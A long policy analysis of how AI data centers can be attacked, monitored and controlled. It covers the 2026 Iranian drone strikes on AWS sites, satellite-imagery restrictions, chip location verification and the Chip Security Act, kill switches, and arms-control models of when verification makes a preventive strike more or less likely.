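The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones across the Middle East. On 1 March drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS at first said that falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 2 March it said that drones had caused the damage and had directly struck two sites in the UAE, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. A nearby drone strike damaged the third site, in Bahrain.

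After drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage. Vogt and Kollars say the attacks disrupted digital services to banks and payment platforms. According to UNIDIR, this was the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centers of this kind.

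Less is known about how Iran chose the sites. Iranian state media said the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). That explanation covers only one of the three sites. UNIDIR finds no public information showing whether any of them was directly contributing to military operations. Iran may have had secret intelligence about how the sites were being used, or it may have attacked without knowing.

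Iran later threatened a much wider group of companies. On 31 March the Guard Corps named 18, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and said it would treat them as legitimate military targets, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). The Guard Corps accused American technology and AI companies of helping to select and track people for assassination. Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Guard Corps, also published a list of American companies' offices and infrastructure, according to Al Jazeera, as cited in Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"*.

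On 4 April debris from an aerial interception fell on the facade of an Oracle building in Dubai's Internet City and injured nobody, The Jerusalem Post reported. Iran's list came four days earlier, and the building houses Oracle's office, according to Lokmat Times' *Oracle Building in Dubai Internet City Sustains Damage From Falling Projectile Debris* (2026). Vogt and Kollars instead date the list after the incident and describe the building as a data center. Dubai's government had dismissed reports of an Iranian attack in the city as "fake news". The damage is therefore poor evidence that Iran can select and hit a particular data center.

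The AWS attacks show that a state can find and damage data centers without data from a monitoring regime, but they are weaker evidence about attacks on training runs. Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish important American companies, hurt the regional organizations that depended on them and threaten further attacks. For those purposes, Iran did not need to know what the chips were computing on 1 March or how soon a job would finish.

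A strike on a training cluster inside China or the United States would be a much graver step, though some American strategists have discussed striking Chinese sites. Vogt and Kollars expect national borders to protect such clusters from all but the most aggressive attacks. A government considering a strike would want to be more certain that it had found the right cluster and that destroying it would matter, so monitoring data would be more useful to it than to Iran.

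### Who could still buy satellite images?

Commercial satellite companies restricted their images within days of the start of the war. In early March the Californian company Planet Labs began to delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, though not Iran, by 96 hours. It did not say whether the American government had requested the delay, according to SpaceWar. On 9 March Planet extended the delay to 14 days and included Iran. It wanted to prevent hostile forces from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026).

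Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but had decided on its own to restrict imagery, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Its competitor Vantor limited access to images of parts of the Middle East and also said no government had required it to. Vantor's controls can restrict who may order new images or buy existing ones of areas where allied forces are operating.

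Planet told customers on 4 April that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, at the US government's request. It said the government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet applied the rule to images taken since 9 March and released others case by case, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The Pentagon would not comment on whether it had made such a request. Planet began restoring access in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but in late November Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described the restoration as partial.

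The European Union also restricted its free images. In May, American officials asked it to delay data from its Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical satellites over part of the Gulf of Oman. In July, the EU's member governments agreed to a 24-hour delay (Council of the EU, *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo*, 2026). The investigative group Bellingcat later found similar delays over Gaza, Israel and other areas, beginning on 28 March. In November, the European Commission confirmed that it restricts some images but would not say where, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). The Commission does not normally announce such restrictions.

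It is unclear whether the restrictions hindered Iran. American officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial images to select targets, but they have not published proof. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. In Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security nonprofit, said the restrictions seemed to affect the American public's understanding of the war more than the battlefield.

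Compute monitors may lose access to commercial images during a crisis, when they need them most. The United States and China could still use their own satellites. The reference agreement's technical secretariat, third countries and independent researchers would lose much more if they relied on companies whose largest customer is one of the parties. They could buy from suppliers in several countries, but those governments can also restrict their companies. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the US House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the companies that work with the government. Such a plan could make future restrictions easier to impose.

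Delaying the release of satellite images also protects data centers less than it protects ships and troops. When the EU held back images of the Red Sea for 24 to 48 hours in April 2025, Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggested that the aim may have been to deny Yemen's Houthi movement accurate ship positions. An old image is of little use for attacking a ship that has moved, but a two-week-old image still shows an attacker where to find a data center. A two-week delay would also use up almost half the warning time for a training run that takes 29 days. A general delay could therefore weaken verification while doing little to protect the site, although it would slow an attacker's assessment of the damage.

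### When may a state lawfully attack a data center?

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, does not treat a data center as a lawful target merely because an enemy company owns it. UNIDIR explains the test for a site that serves both civilians and armed forces. The site becomes a military objective only if it meets two conditions:

- It makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
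- Its total or partial destruction would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data center that processes drone video for an army during a battle could meet both conditions. One that trains a commercial model is a harder case. Under the law, a site's "purpose" includes its intended future use, so an attacker might argue that the army plans to use the finished model. The attacker would still have to show a definite advantage in the present circumstances, and a general fear of what the model might make possible would be a weak basis for that.

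UNIDIR says that backup capacity must not affect the assessment of military advantage. If that is right, a data center that otherwise meets the test remains a lawful target even if its owner can move the work elsewhere. A planner may still decide that attacking it would achieve too little to be worthwhile.

An attack on a data center that meets the test is lawful only if the attacker takes precautions to spare civilians and does not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This is a serious constraint when banks, hospitals and an army share the same servers. Staff who run a data center are civilians and keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR leaves open whether operating a data center that also serves the military could count as direct participation, and whether stored data can itself be a military objective.

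These rules govern only how states fight. A government that bombed a foreign data center in peacetime would also have to justify the attack under the United Nations Charter, which prohibits force between states except in self-defense or with Security Council authorization. Most international lawyers reject a right to use force against a threat that is not yet imminent. A preventive attack on a training run would therefore be very hard to justify legally, even if the finished model would have had military uses.

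An attacker could cite monitoring logs that showed military work on a cluster as evidence that the site was a lawful target, while a reliable record of purely civilian use would count against that claim. Governments also have a duty to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. UNIDIR asks whether this duty would require them to physically separate military and civilian data centers. Separation would make it easier to spare civilian services but would also make the military clusters easier for a rival to identify.

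## When does a monitoring device become a means of enforcement?

A government that could switch off a rival's chips would have less need to bomb the building that holds them. Some proposed monitoring devices could give it that power. The table ranks the main types by how much control they give an outside party. The last column shows what happens if the host cuts the connection or the network fails.

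| What the device does | What the outside party gains | If the connection is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Records the chip's work | Evidence that an inspector can collect later | The chips keep running and the records stay on site |
| Reports those records | Regular information about how the owner uses the chips | The chips keep running but the reports stop |
| Reports the chip's location | A rough idea of where the chips are | The chips keep running but their location becomes uncertain |
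| Stops the chip unless someone renews its license | The power to end the work by withholding renewal | The chips stop when the license expires |
| Stops the chip on command | The power to end the work at a chosen moment | The chips keep running because the command cannot arrive |

A monitoring device becomes a means of enforcement when the hardware itself can carry out a penalty, through a required license or a shutdown command. If the device only records or reports, people have to read the evidence, decide what it means and put pressure on the owner.

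A device that reports a chip's location can easily become a means of control. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. Printer makers already use region locks to make their machines reject cartridges sold in other parts of the world. A milder lock would only slow the exchange of data between chips. Enforcement can also happen outside the device. Every mobile phone sends an identity number when it joins a network, and the network can turn away a phone reported stolen. Similarly, a law could require cloud companies to refuse any chip without a valid license, even if the chip could only identify itself.

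Some proposed hardware combines observation and control. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, mounted with an AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or restrict which other chips that chip can exchange data with. A host might agree to the snapshots and later find that a software update had activated the controls. Separating the reporting hardware from the control hardware would reduce this worry.

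Scher and Thiergart also discuss a fixed restriction that no foreign official could tighten during a crisis. Engineers would connect a group of, say, 128 chips by fast links but allow very little data in or out of the group. The chips could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but they could not usefully join a training run spread over thousands of chips. Inspectors would have to check that the owner had not added faster cables.

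### How a location check works

A location check has to work even when the owner wants to defeat it. GPS is a poor choice, because IAPS says that anyone can fake its signals for as little as about $200. The signals also often fail to penetrate data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Researchers prefer to time a message between the chip and a trusted "landmark" server in a known place:

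1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance that the message could have traveled.

The owner cannot prepare a reply in advance because the number is random. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

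maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds over fiber puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The owner can add more delay to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than the speed of the signal allows. Signals travel about 50 percent faster by radio than through fiber, so a cautious government would allow for 1,500 kilometers if the owner might have built a radio link.

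Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore receives its reply after 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not in China, though it could still be in Indonesia. A server in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, would need a faster reply to rule out China, because Shanghai is only about 900 kilometers away. Over fiber, a reply within 8 milliseconds would exclude Shanghai, but a 10-millisecond reply would not.

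A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been smuggled, since network congestion may also cause the delay. Each reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server, so using several servers narrows the area where it could be. IAPS gives a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method. The more precise estimates rely on how long messages normally take to travel a given distance, and an owner with a private fiber line could send replies faster than that. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

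The method depends on the owner being unable to extract the secret key. With the key, a computer beside the landmark server could answer for a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the checks, concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it argues that the checks would deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

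Coarse location is more useful for export control than for the reference agreement. It can show that a chip has not left the country where its buyer promised to keep it, but not whether the chip is taking part in a forbidden training run. It would not help an attacker much either, because a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometers covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, a third of the area of China. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometers covers only about 314 square kilometers. Thousands of chips reporting from one such circle would reveal a large cluster, and satellite images could probably show which building held it.

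### The Chip Security Act

American interest in location checks comes mainly from concern about chip smuggling. Shell companies import Nvidia chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location checks.

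The Senate bill would have required built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is more flexible. Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defense bill in June 2026. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted an exported AI chip. Audits, attestations from a trusted company and timed messages would all qualify. The department could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States.

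On the scale above, the Act stops at reporting location. The amendment says that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch shuts a chip down remotely, and geofencing limits what it can do outside set boundaries. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms. This is an overstatement, because the department could be free to require them even if the amendment doesn't direct it to. The amendment also tells the department to study ways of preventing unauthorized use, and allows it to require stronger mechanisms later. A foreign buyer could easily suspect that stronger controls will follow location reporting.

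The industry's main objections concern feasibility and security. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location functions could give attackers a new way into the chips.

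The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Accounts disagree about its progress in November. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's defense bill already included the Act, while Newsroom America described the Act as still under consideration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Congress had not passed the location requirement as of 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

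On 30 November, Nvidia said that certain overseas cloud providers must now use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. But it sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

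In 2027, Foster plans to propose a bill requiring every advanced chip to verify a license before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Unlike the Chip Security Act, that bill would go beyond observing chips to controlling them.

### China and the H20

China objected long before any such requirement became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market with performance reduced to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' demands for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It told the company to explain itself and supply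 documents, but published no evidence that the H20 contained either function.

Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a statement a few days later, it said "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a built-in shutdown function would help hackers. Critics of location checks make a similar argument by comparing the checks to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that would have given the government a way to read private communications.

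Neither side could easily settle the matter. A chip like the H20 has tens of billions of transistors, and its software changes with every update, so a buyer can't prove that it lacks a hidden function. The regulator based its argument partly on what American politicians wanted future chips to do. A proposal for monitoring can therefore make a rival distrust hardware it already owns, even if the proposal never becomes law.

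Trade in more powerful chips has not restored that trust. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Unless sales resume, a control function in new American chips would reach few data centers inside China. It could still affect Chinese developers who rent chips in other countries, a practice the department moved to restrict in November.

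### What a shutdown command does in a crisis

A shutdown command would be faster than a missile and would not kill anyone directly, and the sender could reverse it. The command raises F, the value of striking first, in the inequality from the first section. Leaders who would never order a missile strike on a data center in Shanghai might be willing to switch it off, especially if they thought China would treat the shutdown as a trade dispute.

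A shutdown command works only while the chips are connected. A host that expects the command can block the messages or unplug the network, so the sender has a reason to send it before diplomacy has failed. An expiring license does not create this pressure, because disconnecting the chips would not keep them running. But the host would know in advance when the chips might stop working.

The host might then rush to finish the run. The illustrative 100-megawatt site needs about 49 days to perform 10^26 operations. A 30-day license, renewed just before the dispute, would leave time for about 61 percent of the run, and two such sites together could complete all of it in about 25 days. A seven-day license would leave a single site time for only 14 percent, but an eight-day network failure would then also stop the chips of users who had done nothing wrong.

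A state that fears a rival will disable its chips can also replace them with chips of its own design. It could prefer these even if they were slower or less efficient, because they would carry no foreign lock. But they might carry no foreign monitoring device either, so a threat to disable hardware could leave the monitoring state knowing less about its rival.

Retaliation is the most dangerous response to a shutdown. If the chips in several Chinese data centers stopped at once, Beijing would have to work out whether the cause was a software fault, a criminal attack, a penalty for one training run or the start of a war. Because the same clusters may support banks and military intelligence, a shutdown meant to stop a single model could look like an attempt to blind China's armed forces, and China might retaliate before it knew the cause.

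American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the power to disable them would fall mainly to Washington. China could not respond the same way, because American laboratories do not depend on Chinese chips. The House amendment would make the burden even more unequal by exempting chips inside the United States. China could retaliate with a cyberattack or by withholding exports of critical minerals, either of which would spread the dispute beyond AI.

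Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action so that no government could act alone. But if the accused state had a veto, it could block justified penalties as well as abusive ones. Without a veto, it would have to trust that the other parties were not simply following the chip supplier's government.

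### Is switching off chips better than bombing them?

The case for remote shutdown is that the alternatives may be worse. Sanctions are unlikely to stop a training run that lasts seven weeks. A government that feared the finished model might see no option but to bomb the data center. That would kill people, and the owner might need years to rebuild. A shutdown leaves the building and its staff unharmed, and the owner can regain use of the chips by complying.

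Whether this makes war less likely depends on how often shutdown would replace bombing, and how often a government would use it when it would otherwise have done neither. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a shutdown command a government would bomb in 5 percent of serious crises. With the command, it bombs in 1 percent and shuts down chips in another 30 percent. If w is the share of shutdowns that lead to armed conflict, the command reduces the overall risk only if

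1% + (30% × w) < 5%

so w must be below about 13 percent. If the government used the command in only 10 percent of crises, w could be as high as 40 percent. No government is known to have disabled a rival's AI chips in a confrontation, so there is no record from which to estimate these figures.

An agreement could help keep w low. Both parties would have to accept in advance which violations justify a shutdown, and the shutdown command would have to affect only the chips involved in the violation. Keeping military systems on other chips would make a shutdown look less like the start of a war. The parties could also agree to try milder penalties first. A shutdown imposed by one government without such an agreement would be closer to sabotage, even if it was meant to avoid bloodshed.

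The shutdown command would also have to reach the chips running the forbidden job. If the host were using domestic or smuggled hardware for that job, the command would disable its declared clusters while the run continued elsewhere. The other government would still have to decide whether to bomb, and it would already have provoked the host.

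## Does seeing more of a rival's compute make a strike more or less likely?

Before a government bombs a rival's data center or switches off the chips inside, it has to judge what the rival is doing there and whether an attack would work. Monitoring improves both judgments, so it can make an attack look either unnecessary or more likely to succeed. Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control, and their theory also explains why rivals may refuse monitoring that would benefit both.

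### The transparency-security tradeoff

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for this, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors may also recruit spies, help to organize a coup or gather targeting information for a limited strike.

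Their model has a host, which may secretly build a new weapon, and a monitor, which may respond. The host decides whether to open itself to monitoring. It will keep an agreement only if it would lose more from being caught than it could gain by cheating. If we ignore the lower value that states place on future gains, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort to build the weapon succeeds in one period.
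- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together would lose if the agreement collapsed.
- G is the host's gain from having the weapon, compared with its position after a collapse.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is detected, because in the model the monitor always notices a finished weapon. The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises if the host can finish the weapon quickly or the weapon would be decisive. Monitoring would therefore have to be very reliable if a forbidden training run takes only seven weeks.

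A monitor can sometimes meet the requirement with its own satellites and spies. This seems unlikely for data centers, since satellites show little of what the chips are doing, so the host would have to cooperate. But as the host opens up and τ rises, the monitor's prospects in a war may also improve. Beyond some point, it would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that τ stay below this point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor must detect 80 percent of violations to deter the host from cheating, but would know enough to profit from an attack once it could detect 60 percent. No level of access would then satisfy both states.

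In the model, some agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would arm no faster than it would without an agreement, and the monitor would respond no more slowly. Both would save the cost of an arms race while they complied. The obstacle is that the monitor cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. Better detectors alone may therefore not produce an agreement on compute.

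The tradeoff can also be worse for one party than for the other. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose less of a security risk in a country where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites, because outsiders already know much and few military secrets are nearby. By this reasoning, the same inspections might worry Chinese leaders more than American leaders.

Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the tradeoff in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, although the tradeoff did not cause all of that arming. Their model is less suited to crises because it treats sanctions, an arms buildup and a bombing raid as the same kind of response, and because its monitor can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm.

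New technology does not necessarily ease the tradeoff. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can help a state check an agreement but can also make its espionage more effective. Daley describes how this could become a vicious circle in compute monitoring. A host that fears espionage restricts access, which increases doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which makes the host fear espionage more.

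### Is AI in a "dead zone" for arms control?

The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the differences with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, where states deploy it and how fast an owner can convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

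If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, inspectors are more likely to come across other secrets. The table shows the four combinations, with Vaynman and Volpe's examples.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement (long-range ballistic missiles from about 1970) | Agreement possible if inspectors have limited access (warships and aircraft) |
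| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections necessary but tolerable (nuclear technology) | Agreement very unlikely (drones and cyber weapons) |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of wide use and low distinguishability the "dead zone". They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost every one in this zone. Armed drones show why. To check a ban, inspectors might have to visit civilian drone factories, where they would learn which factories could make military drones in wartime. Their government could then add those factories to its target list or plan to sabotage them.

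Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in the dead zone in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. They point out that an algorithm for managing supply chains can also coordinate a swarm of drones. Verifying limits on such systems might require a state to reveal its algorithms, its training data and how its forces use AI. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's conventional forces.

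The evidence for this claim is weaker than for the other technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded from their data set any technology that only improves other weapons, and their later chapter describes AI as one of these. The failure to limit drones and cyber weapons is therefore evidence about AI only by analogy. The chapter is also mainly about limits on how states use AI, whereas the reference agreement limits only undeclared computing. A monitor would not need to know whether a declared run was for a hospital or an army, but it would still have to tell training from inference, and the cluster it examined might also be doing military work.

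Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already used the 2023 framework to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would stand out from ordinary civilian development because it would need the largest data centers, and that the economy would not depend on superintelligence before it was built. States could reduce the security risk of inspections by keeping training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI.

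They also think that imperfect verification would be enough, because a race would be dangerous even for the winner. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if racing alone were worth 12, each state would do better to race whatever its rival did. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that winning would be dangerous.

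The history of rockets suggests governments can separate military from civilian uses. American and Soviet talks on freezing ballistic missiles failed in 1964 largely because it was hard to tell long-range missiles from space rockets, according to Vaynman and Volpe. By the 1970s both countries kept missiles in remote underground silos and launched satellites from pads above ground. The silos were meant to help the missiles survive an attack, but separating them this way also made limits easier to verify.

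Separating AI clusters could reduce what inspectors learn about a country's armed forces, but it would make computing less efficient, because an owner could no longer move spare chips freely between military and civilian jobs. It also would not protect the training cluster, which a preventive attacker would most want to destroy. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that concentrating a project in one place for secrecy would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. They also note that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a superintelligence project harder to recognize.

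### A simple model of the decision to strike

Once a state has accepted monitoring, its safety depends on how the other side responds to the readings. The following model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A government strikes if

q × s × L > K

- q is its belief that the rival is breaking out, expressed as a probability.
- s is the chance that a strike would work.
- L is the loss that a successful strike would avert.
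- K is the cost of the war that would follow.

Suppose that q is 0.3 and L is 100. Without monitoring, s is 0.5, so the expected gain from a strike is 15. Monitoring raises s to 0.8, because the government learns which cluster to hit and when. The monitoring system detects 90 percent of breakouts. If there is no breakout, it gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The government uses each reading to revise its belief:

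- q after a clean reading = (0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = about 0.04
- q after an alarm = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = about 0.89

If the signal is lost, the government goes back to its original belief of 0.3. But it remembers what it learned about the site, so s stays at 0.8.

| Situation | q | s | Expected gain | If war costs 10 | If war costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
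| No monitoring | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Strike | No strike |
| Clean reading | 0.04 | 0.8 | about 3.5 | No strike | No strike |
| Alarm | 0.89 | 0.8 | about 71 | Strike | Strike |
| Signal lost | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | Strike | Strike |

If the loss from war is 10, monitoring makes peace more likely. The government would have attacked on suspicion alone, but now it holds back after a clean reading. An innocent rival that the government would certainly have attacked now faces a 5 percent chance of attack from a single reading.

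If war costs 20, monitoring makes an attack more likely. The government would have left its rival alone without monitoring, but it attacks after an alarm, even a false one. It also attacks if the signal is lost, because it loses the reassurance but keeps the targeting information. If s had stayed at 0.5, the expected gain after a lost signal would have been 15 again, and the government would have held back.

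With the other numbers unchanged, monitoring can prevent a strike if the cost of war is between about 3.5 and 15, and can cause one if the cost is between 15 and about 71. When the cost is between 15 and 24, a lost signal is enough to cause a strike. Monitoring therefore does the most good when a government is already close to attacking, but it can endanger the rival when the government would otherwise have stayed at peace.

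A false alarm can be dangerous even if the government was not very suspicious beforehand. If q starts at only 0.03, nearly two out of three alarms would be false, but an alarm would still raise the expected gain from a strike to about 29, enough to justify an attack if the loss from war is 20. With s at 0.5, the gain would be only about 18. Repeated readings add to the risk. If the system gave a reading every month and its errors were independent, an innocent rival would have a 46 percent chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year.

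### What the model leaves out

The model treats the cost of war as fixed, so it leaves out the rival's decision about whether and how to retaliate. A strike could fail to stop the training run and still provoke retaliation. By threatening severe retaliation, the rival could raise K enough to deter an attack even after an alarm.

The rival's fear of attack is also missing. Its leaders can see that monitoring has made their clusters easier to hit. They might move the work, cut the signal or attack first, and any of these would alarm the monitoring government. The inequality for crisis stability describes this danger.

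The model also leaves out what a government might infer from a lost signal. If a host that is breaking out cuts the signal half the time, and an innocent host loses it only 5 percent of the time, a lost signal should raise q from 0.3 to about 0.81. The expected gain from a strike would then be about 65, close to its value after an alarm. But a one-hour fault after months of clean readings should hardly change the government's belief, which would stay near 0.04. Rules about outages could help governments tell these cases apart.

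A host may also cut off monitoring because it fears the monitor. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had no forbidden weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether Iraq had ended its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 war. A Chinese or American government that disconnected its meters to protect its data centers might likewise look as if it had begun a forbidden training run.

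The model may overstate the danger of monitoring because it leaves out deterrence. In the model, the rival is equally likely to break out with or without monitoring, but a rival that expects detection has less reason to try. If monitoring reduced q from 0.3 to 0.1 before any reading, a strike after a lost signal would be worth only 8, too little to justify it even if the loss from war were 10. Deterrence is the main benefit of monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's theory, but nobody has measured how large the effect would be for AI training.

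### Is uncertainty the main danger?

Sarah Kreps, a contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster development if other governments could follow it through published tests and the amount of compute in use. She also expects AGI to help leaders predict how a rival will react, though this remains speculative.

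Kreps suggests that tracking compute and energy use could let states show restraint without intrusive inspections. This is too optimistic about the sensors, because a power reading cannot show what the chips are computing. Better monitoring also reassures a government only if it shows that the rival is not breaking out. In the strike model, a government that knows its rival is breaking out would expect to gain 80 from a strike.

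Miles Brundage, another contributor, sees the speed of development as the danger. He argues that companies and states in a close race will neglect safety and security, which will probably lead to a crisis or worse. If he is right, monitoring that eased fears of a surprise might let both sides slow down. Kreps and Brundage disagree about the pace of development, but both want governments to be able to check what others are doing.

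### How strong is the motive to strike?

The case for a preventive attack depends heavily on L, the loss the attack would avert. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that this loss would be smaller than many writers on AGI assume. To end nuclear deterrence, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop almost every one the rival launched. Fearon thinks neither is likely, even with AGI. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its launchers or find new ways to deliver a bomb.

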